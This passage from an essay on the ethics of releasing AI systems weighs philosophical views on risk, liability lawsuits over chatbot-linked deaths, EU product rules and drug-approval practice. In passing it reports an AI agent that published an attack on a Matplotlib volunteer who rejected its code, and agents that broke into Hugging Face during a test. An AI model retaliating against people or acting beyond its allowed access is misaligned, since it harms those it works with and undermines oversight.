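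Rüger objects that this is ad hoc, and that a theory loses much of its value if its defenders can abandon it whenever they dislike its conclusion. The concession seems necessary, but it helps a developer only if there is good evidence that the release will save many more people than it kills.

Endörfer finds a different fault in the ex ante view. Suppose the harm is a serious injury to ten of the million people, and $500,000 would fully make up for each injury. A promise to pay that sum to anyone injured is worth $5 to each person beforehand. The company could instead give everyone $5 at the start and pay the injured nothing more. If people care only about expected value, an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the promise, yet it would be callous to tell ten badly injured people that they'd already had their $5. Most people would prefer the promise because they dislike risk, but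 Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment could win them over and would be just as callous.

### The complaint of whoever is harmed

Ex post contractualists give the victims' complaints their full weight, even before anyone knows who the victims will be. In the million-person case, somebody will almost certainly die. If the agent only saves other people time, none of them would lose anything comparable by going without it, so on this view the release is wrong.

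The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would forbid driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a city resident who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. Such a death is bound to happen eventually in a large city, and the victim has a stronger complaint than anyone who would merely have to travel by other means. In Frick's vaccine case, the ex post view favours paralysing a leg of every child over letting about 1,000 die. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which really avoid adding up harms work only in a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

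Endörfer narrows the objection by applying the ex post view only to foreseeable harm, meaning harm that at least one person can be expected to suffer. In our case, a trial with 1,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of killing anyone, so an ex post contractualist could discount the harm and perhaps permit the trial. But a company could run 1,000 such trials and expect ten deaths, so the threshold for foreseeable harm has to apply to the whole programme.

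Endörfer also argues that an ex post contractualist can allow flying if the airlines compensate victims well enough. This works better for a lost arm than for a death, since nobody can compensate the dead. For harms that can't be compensated, Rüger suggests that ex post contractualists could make the same concession as Frick and let a large overall loss of well-being count separately.

The objection about vaccination is weaker than the one about driving. If the only alternative to a risky vaccine is no vaccine, children will die either way, and those who die without it have just as strong a complaint. Scanlon would break this tie by saving the greater number, although some contractualists would toss a coin. So an ex post contractualist can accept a vaccine that kills a few children and saves many more. The difficulty arises only when the alternative is that many people suffer a lesser harm,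 such as the paralysed legs.

The same tie-break could apply to learning from AI failures. If the release will kill ten people and 100 will foreseeably die without its lessons, the complaints on both sides are equally strong, and release is favoured because more people would die without it. The ex post view can therefore permit a release that the ex ante view forbids, even though philosophers usually consider the ex post view stricter. However, the 100 deaths would have to be about as foreseeable as the ten. Rüger thinks ex post contractualists should consider how likely it is that enough people will die to tip the balance. In the mine example, the chance that at least two of the 100 workers would die is only about 60%. If the lessons only cut the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten million, the company would be accepting ten almost certain deaths to prevent something that would probably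 never have happened.

### A right that gives way to a fair exchange

Hansson starts from rights rather than complaints. He thinks everyone has a prima facie right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. He then asks when that right is overridden.

Hansson allows people to exchange risks. For example, I accept the risk from your driving, and you accept the risk from mine. The risks can also be of different kinds, as when I live beside a factory whose products you use and you live beside one whose products I use. Hansson allows this because letting any risk through as long as the total benefit is greater would be too permissive, and requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed would be too strict. Under the first rule, a factory could endanger its neighbours to enrich everyone else. The second would rule out a stranger's car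 journey, which does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers.

An exchange can still be unfair. In Hansson's example, the members of one class do all the dangerous work and are barely better off than they would be outside society, while another class lives in safety. His final rule therefore permits a risk only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

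Under this rule, the company has to justify the risk to each of the million people, even if the overall benefits outweigh the harms. People who use the agent, or whose hospital uses it, may get a fair return for the risk they bear. But someone abroad who has no access to it and owns no shares in the company may get almost nothing. The case for release is weaker still if the same people bear the risk of one release after another.

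A critic can object that the verdict depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only air travel, Jeb can stop every flight. If it is modern technology as a whole, nearly everyone gains from it and nearly any release passes. Hansson's fairness requirement partly answers this objection, because someone can benefit from modern technology overall and still bear more than a fair share of its risks. But somebody has to decide what a fair share is, and Hansson calls the rule preliminary. It is easier to use the rule to exclude plainly one-sided arrangements than to settle close cases.

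### Does the company use its victims?

People who object to learning from AI failures often feel that the company is using the victims, regardless of how many people are harmed or helped. The traditional way to assess this charge is the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In the standard example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the first pilot acts wrongly and the second may be excused, even if the number of deaths is the same.

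The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the traditional conditions for permissibly causing harm as a side effect. The act must be good or neutral in itself, whoever performs it must not intend the harm, the harm must not produce the benefit, and the benefit must be important enough to justify the harm. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require minimising the harm and looking for less harmful alternatives. A company that releases an AI agent hoping that nobody will die may meet these conditions, but only if it has taken the available precautions.

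Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a version that makes the company's choice harder to justify. He calls it direct agency when an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed as a result, even if the harm itself is of no use. In his view, the agent offensively presumes that the victims are available for its purposes. He allows some such choices, but requires a greater benefit to justify them.

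A company that releases an agent to see what happens to the people exposed is involving them in this way, even if it would be glad to see no injuries. But it may not involve every victim in this way. A driverless-car company that wants to learn how its cars behave around pedestrians needs pedestrians on the street. A chatbot company that studies conversations needs users, but it doesn't need the stranger whom a user later harms on the chatbot's advice, so that stranger's injury is a side effect.

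One objection is that Quinn's distinction seems to penalise careful companies. Suppose two companies release identical agents. One wants to study the failures, while the other wants only revenue and ignores them. Each agent kills ten people, yet only the company that tries to learn appears to be using its victims. A defender of Quinn can answer that the distinction depends on why the company exposed people to risk, and that studying the results afterwards is not in itself wrong. The company that ignores its failures also breaks the duty to minimise harm. But if this answer is right, a company that says it released its agent for the product's benefits and merely learned from the failures cannot also cite the learning as its reason for putting people at risk.

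When critics accuse a company of experimenting on the public, their choice of words may also partly reflect an earlier judgement that the release was wrong. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result.

### Harm, exposure and near misses

The charge is better judged by what the company needs in order to learn. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and one such error in 100 kills somebody. Each use then carries the same 1 in 100,000 risk of death as before. If staff can recognise the errors, a trial in which 3,000 people each use the agent once gives them a 95% chance of seeing at least one, with 0.03 expected deaths. If they notice only the deaths, they need about 300,000 people for the same chance of seeing at least one, and should expect three people to die.

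When the fault lies in a single action, a company can often learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, as with the empty Waymo car that drove into floodwater. The company learns by exposing people to risk, but it learns nothing more if they are injured. If it could have stopped the errors before they did damage and chose not to, it has failed to minimise the harm.

When a chatbot gives bad advice, staff can see the fault in the conversation whether or not the user acts on it, so nobody has to be hurt for them to know that the model should change. They may need to study real users to learn how often people take such advice, but not to decide that a chatbot shouldn't encourage people to starve themselves.

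Near misses are of little use for studying slow damage, such as a gradual weakening of people's judgement, because the evidence is the damage itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a relevant example from Shelly Kagan. Someone who shoves a soldier onto a live grenade to shield others can't claim that the harm to him was unintended, even though the aim was to save lives. A company that exposes people to slow damage in order to measure it is in a similar position if it already expects some of them to suffer. It can reply that it would welcome a result showing no damage, and that medical researchers also measure side effects. But medical researchers ask for consent and must be ready to stop, so those protections matter most when the damage is slow.

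### Risking everyone at once

In the million-person case, each person faces a separate risk. Suppose instead that the release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all one million people and otherwise harms nobody. The expected number of deaths is still ten, and each person's chance of dying is unchanged. A consequentialist who counts only expected deaths sees no difference, and neither does an ex ante contractualist. An ex post contractualist may object less, since it's no longer foreseeable that anyone will die. This is a serious weakness in the ex post view when the risk is to all of humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

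Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that AI developers are taking this kind of risk. He compares Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save the family in the back seat five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible family would refuse. Häggström admits that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. But the possible loss is also vastly greater, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers first. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

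The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström points out that a company can't apply such a limit to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Surviving a few releases is weak evidence that they were safe. No catastrophe followed GPT-5, but if its release had carried a 2% risk, we would still have had a 98% chance of surviving it.

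The argument depends on the estimate of the risk. Häggström puts the current danger from AI development in double-digit percentages, which others dispute. A release with a one in a million chance of killing everyone would have an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, but he hesitates to condemn it on that basis because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can give absurd results. He therefore argues that developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small. He also argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. Together, these claims imply something close to a ban on more powerful models until someone finds a better way to assess them.

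Aaronson replies that waiting is dangerous too, because other threats could destroy humanity and advanced AI might protect us from them. Some people will also die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and an early death is as bad for them as for someone killed by a faulty agent. Someone who believes in Hansson's right against risk can say that the cautious developer does not impose the risk of disease, but a consequentialist has to give these deaths the same weight as deaths caused by AI.

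Whether a delay is worthwhile then depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction, and it may not reduce it at all if nobody does safety work in that time. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a year's delay cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million lives, so it would be worthwhile even if AI could otherwise have prevented every death that year. If it cut the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would save an expected 800,000 lives, which is fewer than would be lost if AI could have saved a million people that year.

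Adding up lives also obscures how much people differ in what they stand to gain or lose. A dying patient might gladly accept a 2% risk of extinction for a cure, but a healthy child has good reason to refuse. Taken strictly, ex ante contractualism favors the patient, because someone facing certain death has a stronger complaint than anyone facing a 2% chance of it, however many people share that chance. To avoid letting one patient put all of humanity at risk, an ex ante contractualist must again accept Frick's concession that a much greater loss of life can override the strongest individual complaint. But the patient needs only the cure, and a developer that used its most powerful model to find one could release the drug while keeping the model locked away.

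## Who bears the harm, and what are they owed?

A developer may be right to release a system and still owe something to the people it hurts. The developer's obligation depends partly on who they are, because those harmed most by AI failures are often not the people who benefit most from the release.

| Group | What they may lose | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Users in distress | Health, money or life | Comfort and good advice, when the system works |
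| Minors | The same, with less ability to judge what they read | Help with schoolwork, entertainment |
| Third parties | Life, data or time | Often nothing directly |
| Volunteers who maintain software | Unpaid time, reputation | Help with writing code and finding real bugs |
| People in countries with little say | Any of the above | A useful product, if they can get it |
| Most users | Time and money, through occasional errors | A useful product |
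| Developers and investors | Money and reputation | Revenue, knowledge and a more valuable company |
| Future people | Everything, if there is a catastrophe | Safer systems, if the lessons carry over |

Lawsuits identify some of the people in these groups. Five of the first eight ChatGPT cases that lawyers asked a California court to group together concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Some victims were not users of the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

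Volunteers who maintain free software mostly lose time to AI systems. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free software project curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports it received were worthless AI output, which his team still had to check. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent then published an article attacking his character.

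Distance makes it harder for people to object to harm from AI systems. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his parents had to sue OpenAI in San Francisco, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They have no vote on the American laws that will decide their case.

Nobody knows how large each group of victims is. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms linked to AI, draws mainly on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the archive, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If the use of AI more than doubled in that time, the number of incidents per use fell. The count may also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI failures.

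News reports are more likely to cover deaths than wasted time, and more likely to cover harm in countries with a large English-language press. They also miss harms that the victims don't notice, such as two of Claude's break-ins. An archive can also overstate harm by recording an allegation that a court later rejects. The data are good evidence of the kinds of people who get hurt, but they can't show what share of the harm each group bears.

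### When a justified harm leaves a debt

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks the hiker acted rightly but should still pay for the furniture.

*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* is a well-known American case of this kind. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm arose. The captain signalled for a tug, but none could come. His crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out or broke. The waves drove the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage.

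In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If the storm had thrown a drifting ship against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing.

Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam*, Vermont's highest court had ruled that a dock owner could be liable for casting off a family's boat as it sheltered from a storm. Under the two decisions, a dock owner can't refuse a boat in an emergency, but he has a right to payment. Third parties exposed to AI can't refuse either, so they have a similar claim to payment.

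The claim against an AI developer is stronger in one respect, because the developer made the system that caused the harm, while the captain didn't make the storm. It is weaker in another, because the shipowner saved his own property, while a developer may say that what it learns protects everyone. But that suggests everyone should help to pay, not that the victims should bear the loss alone.

Two judges dissented in *Vincent* because they thought that someone who builds a dock and does business with ships accepts the risk of storm damage. This is a fair point about some users of AI, such as a programmer who lets an agent edit files after reading a clear warning that it may delete them. It doesn't apply to Hugging Face or Suzanne Adams, who did not accept the risk.

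A duty to pay also improves decisions. A shipowner who doesn't have to pay for damage to a dock will destroy $500 of someone else's property to save a $300 ship, but will let the ship go if he has to pay. A developer that must pay for the bounded harm it causes has to count that harm when deciding whether to release a system. The danger is that payment comes to look like permission to cause harm. *Vincent* doesn't support that idea, because the court decided that the captain had acted properly before it asked who should pay. The case also concerned damage to a dock, and a prudent captain has no comparable right to sacrifice a stranger's life to save his ship.

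### Paying without proof of fault

Vaccination protects almost everyone and badly injures a few. In the early 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has accepted claims since 1988.

A tax on each vaccine dose pays for the programme. The tax is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. An injured person files a claim against the government, and officials called special masters decide it. The claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer or the doctor did anything wrong.

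Claimants do have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, but an official table makes this easier for some. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, for example, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows otherwise. For injuries not in the table, claimants have to prove the cause. The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Families of people who died receive $250,000. The programme usually pays claimants' lawyers even when the claim fails, provided it had reasonable grounds.

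By mid-2025 the programme had paid about $5.4 billion and compensated around 12,000 of the roughly 25,000 claims it had decided, or about one award for every million doses. Many awards are settlements in which the government doesn't accept that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of awards is a poor measure of how many injuries vaccines caused.

The programme has serious faults. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limits, which would be over $700,000 each if they had kept up with inflation. A claimant generally has only three years from the first symptom to file. There are few special masters, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2014 that most claims took several years. Covid-19 vaccines fell under a separate emergency scheme that pays nothing for pain and suffering and gives people one year to claim. By 2025 that scheme had received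 thousands of claims and paid a few dozen.

Manufacturers also received legal protection in return. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court decided that the 1986 law prevents people from suing over a vaccine's design. This protection is easier to accept for vaccines than for AI because regulators examine a vaccine before anyone can sell it. If an AI developer could pay a small tax and never face a lawsuit over its designs, it would have less reason to make them safe.

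A fund for AI could avoid this by paying victims quickly and then recovering the money from any developer that had been careless. The sums could be manageable, since a levy of 10 cents a month on each of 800 million users would raise $960 million a year, enough for 3,840 payments of $250,000. The table of presumed injuries would be harder to design. It would work well for break-ins, where computer logs can show that an agent took someone's data, but badly for a suicide or a divorce, where a chatbot may be one influence among many.

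### What the lawsuits have decided

Without such a fund, victims in the United States have to sue. Many rely on product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. It is unclear whether this covers software, because courts have often treated software as a service or as information. The law firm Anderson Kill describes the early chatbot cases as tests of whether AI software counts as a product.

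Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first of these cases to attract wide attention. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In October 2024 she sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about alleged faults in its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech.

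The case never reached trial. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms. A settlement can pay a family years earlier than a trial would, but it leaves the next family to argue the same points again.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for suicide and that OpenAI put profit before safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argues, among other defences, that Adam broke terms of service forbidding users to seek advice on self-harm, that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that he told ChatGPT that people around him had ignored his requests for help (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse"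 of ChatGPT*).

The argument about causation is serious, and a court will need the full conversations to judge it. The argument from the terms of service is much weaker, because a company that offers a sympathetic listener to hundreds of millions of people can expect some of them to talk about suicide. OpenAI also called the misuse "unforeseeable", which is hard to reconcile with iterative deployment, since developers who use that approach expect users to surprise them.

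National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court in San Francisco consolidated twelve cases against the company in February 2026. More have followed, including one over the death of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died that same month after stopping her medication on a schedule that GPT-4o had allegedly drawn up. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI says that it has withdrawn that model and that newer ones are better at spotting emergencies.

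IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rules firmly forbid its models to reproduce copyrighted text but treat the guidance on medical advice as less binding. Lawyers for Wan's parents conclude from this that OpenAI knew how to build the protection she needed. The copyright rule shows that a firm rule was possible, but a rule against all advice on medicines would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone that a dose is dangerous.

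Third parties must also show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, California's psychotherapists have had a duty to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. In November 2026, OpenAI told a federal court that this standard should not apply to it in the lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist knows the patient and has training that ChatGPT's operators lack. But a company that already scans conversations for signs of violence may have better warning than a therapist, and it could act on the clearest cases without taking on a therapist's other duties.

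The rulings in the Soelberg and Adams cases have so far settled little. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit for Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state case for his mother's estate, because ChatGPT might have contributed to one death but not the other. The judge didn't decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

American states have also sued OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, eight of them accused the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, so the attack on Hugging Face may come before a court through a state's consumer law (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). OpenAI responded to the eight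 states that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are ahead of many competitors' (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). State suits can force a company to change, but the penalties they win often go to the state rather than to the people harmed.

Google, like OpenAI, has been sued. In November 2026 a suit alleged that its Gemini chatbot had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

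### The European Union's new rules

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the EU has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm.

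The evidence usually belongs to the company, so the Directive also lets a court order the company to disclose it, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a company can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose only with a later software update under its control. ChatGPT's flattering update would have been an obvious case for this rule if it had come two years later.

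In most of the EU, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect if nobody could have discovered it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An AI developer might argue that this defence covers every failure that only real use reveals. But the defence depends on what could have been discovered, not on what the company looked for. It would probably have failed for the flattering update, which a simple test could have caught. It might succeed for a truly novel failure, and the user would then bear the loss.

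The Directive leaves out other victims. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not. The agents that attacked it were also part of an internal test, and the Directive probably doesn't cover a research model that was never marketed. People also cannot claim for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the financial losses an AI agent causes them.

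A second law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, could have helped with some of these gaps by making it easier for victims, including businesses, to prove that a developer's fault had caused their loss. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, leaving such claims to each country's own law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The break-ins of 2026 have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new law, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. Such a law would need the support of the centrist parties, which were split on the issue in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

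American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue their developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over professional use if they publish how their models work and what the models' limits are. A narrower California law, in effect since January 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

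### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

All these rules make a developer pay for harm that has occurred. They give it little reason to worry about a catastrophe, because afterwards there might be no court to sue in and no company able to pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts would add them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it had taken, even if it had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

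Suppose a release has a one in a million chance of killing a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion, which no company could pay, and the expected loss is $10 million. Suppose the same fault also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that costs someone $500,000 and reveals the danger. If the court adds $100 million in punitive damages after such an accident, the company faces a 10% chance of paying them, for an expected cost of $10 million. That equals the expected loss it was imposing on everyone else, so it now has reason to spend up to $10 million on removing the fault.

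The calculation depends on two probabilities that experts disagree about, and a jury might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Weil can reply that ordinary law also gets the amount wrong, because it charges nothing for the risk. That is a good reason to charge something for it, but it doesn't help a court choose between $100,000 and $100 million.

The punitive damages in the example, at 200 times the victim's loss, may also be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Weil wants to deter risk rather than punish past wrongs, and a legislature could write that purpose into law, but the courts might not accept the distinction.

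Some catastrophes may not be preceded by a smaller accident, so there would be no case in which to award the damages. Others may be so large that a company couldn't pay the damages. If the same release risked killing all 8 billion people, the award would have to be $800 billion. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying that much has no financial reason to care about the rest. Weil therefore suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would examine the risk before release.

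The proposal could also discourage honesty. Anthropic searched its own records and published the break-ins it found. If each one had exposed it to $100 million in damages, its lawyers might have advised against searching. A court could reduce the award for a company that reports its own near misses and increase it for one that hides them. Without such a rule, the proposal might suppress the evidence it depends on.

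### Where money falls short

Payment can replace a dock, but it can't compensate the dead, so a developer can't justify accepting deaths by promising to pay for them, as it might with damaged property. Payment after a death goes to the survivors, who may need it for lost income or care, and an award is also a public record that someone was responsible.

Payment also fails when nobody can tell who the victims are. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of suicides in some group from 100 a year to 110. It has caused ten deaths, but each family can show only a 9% chance that theirs was one of them. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so all 110 families could lose. A fund could pay every family 9% of a full award, and the company would then pay about as much as if it had fully compensated the ten families it harmed. But most of the money would go to families the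 company had not harmed, and the other ten would get far too little.

California's courts have accepted statistics for a related problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. But those women could show that the drug had injured them. The families suing chatbot companies know which company made the product and have to prove that it caused the harm.

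People harmed by an AI product may struggle to collect compensation if its developer runs short of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, and its planned auction starts from a $20 million bid by Disney (Archer, 2026, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In a bankruptcy, people with unsettled injury claims generally have to wait behind lenders whose loans are secured by the company's assets. Yet in 2024 Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that also brought it Character.AI's founders (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Large gains from a risky product can therefore leave the company years before the people it injured get to court.

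American nuclear operators must arrange money for accident compensation in advance. Each large reactor must carry about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country must pay into a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give developers a financial interest in one another's safety, although $16 billion would cover only a small fraction of the largest losses that developers discuss.

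### Notice, publication and repair

Victims of AI failures also need some things sooner than a court award can provide them, and prompt notice is the easiest to provide. An organisation that knows an agent has stolen its passwords can change them that day, but it can't act if the developer is still deciding what to announce. A chatbot company could similarly put a warning on conversations held with a version it has since withdrawn, so that anyone following medical advice from that version would know to check it.

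A developer that justifies releasing an AI system by what it will learn also owes the public those findings. If it keeps them secret, its competitors will have to learn the same things by harming more people. Confidential settlements add to the secrecy, and much of the evidence can stay hidden even in open litigation. Adam Raine's conversations, for example, are under seal, which protects his privacy but prevents outside researchers from studying how ChatGPT's safeguards worked.

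Companies fear that whatever they publish will help the people suing them. American law already gives them some protection, since a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair as proof that the original product was defective. The protection is broader in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board publishes what it believes caused a crash. Plaintiffs can't use that conclusion as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use the underlying facts. The same arrangement for AI would let investigators write frankly without taking away the victims' right to sue.

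The change in practice has to last, and the companies' records on this are mixed. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors after the Raine suit but, as Thubron notes, relaxed some of its other mental-health restrictions a month later. It also kept GPT-4o available for almost ten months after withdrawing a flattering update to the model, until 13 February 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died. Mathias Habib's parents are asking for damages and also want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe.

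## How does learning after release compare with approval before release?

Drug companies already face the kind of independent check that Mathias Habib's parents want for ChatGPT. Under approval before release, a company may not sell a drug until it has shown a regulator evidence that the drug is safe. Even under this rule, regulators learn by letting companies expose people to drugs that might hurt them.

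### How a drug reaches patients

A company first tests a new drug on cell cultures and animals, which takes two to six and a half years, according to Merck Manual's *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. In the United States, it must then send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for human trials. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* explains that the agency has 30 days to review the plan, and that this review protects volunteers from unreasonable risks.

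The human trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, 20 to 80 healthy volunteers take the drug so researchers can check its basic safety at different doses. In phase 2, up to about 100 people who have the illness, or may develop it, take the drug, and researchers look for benefits and side effects. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The FDA puts this group at 300 to 3,000 people, though some trials are much bigger. Only 25% to 30% of drugs get past phase 3.

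Some volunteers are hurt in drug trials. In March 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital received an experimental antibody called TGN1412, one after another, within little more than an hour. All six suffered organ failure, although the dose was 500 times smaller than one that animals had tolerated. Researchers now usually give the first dose of such a drug to one person and wait before treating the next. If they had done so in London, they would have learned that the drug was dangerous after injuring one man instead of six.

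Before a phase 3 trial starts, the company has to name its endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug works, so that it can't pick whichever measure looks best after seeing the results. In many large trials, a board of outside experts also examines the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial.

In 1989 such a board halted part of a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors had been prescribing drugs of this kind because they assumed a steadier heartbeat would save lives. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

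A monitoring board needs a stopping rule fixed in advance because early results fluctuate. Suppose it would stop a trial over any difference that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. If it checks the results five times, the probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Boards therefore usually require much stronger evidence at the first few checks than at the last.

Companies and regulators keep monitoring a drug for side effects after it is approved and goes on sale, a stage that the Merck Manual calls phase 4. They do this because a trial of 3,000 people will probably reveal a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 but miss one that affects one in 100,000.

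This surveillance can fail too. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. It is similarly hard to tell from a single suicide whether a chatbot contributed to it.

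Approval regimes, like iterative deployment, accept harm in order to learn, but they put the steps in a safer order. A few people who have agreed to the risk face it first. The researchers decide in advance what question they want to answer and when they will stop. The public gets the product only if the results are good enough.

### The two mistakes a regulator can make

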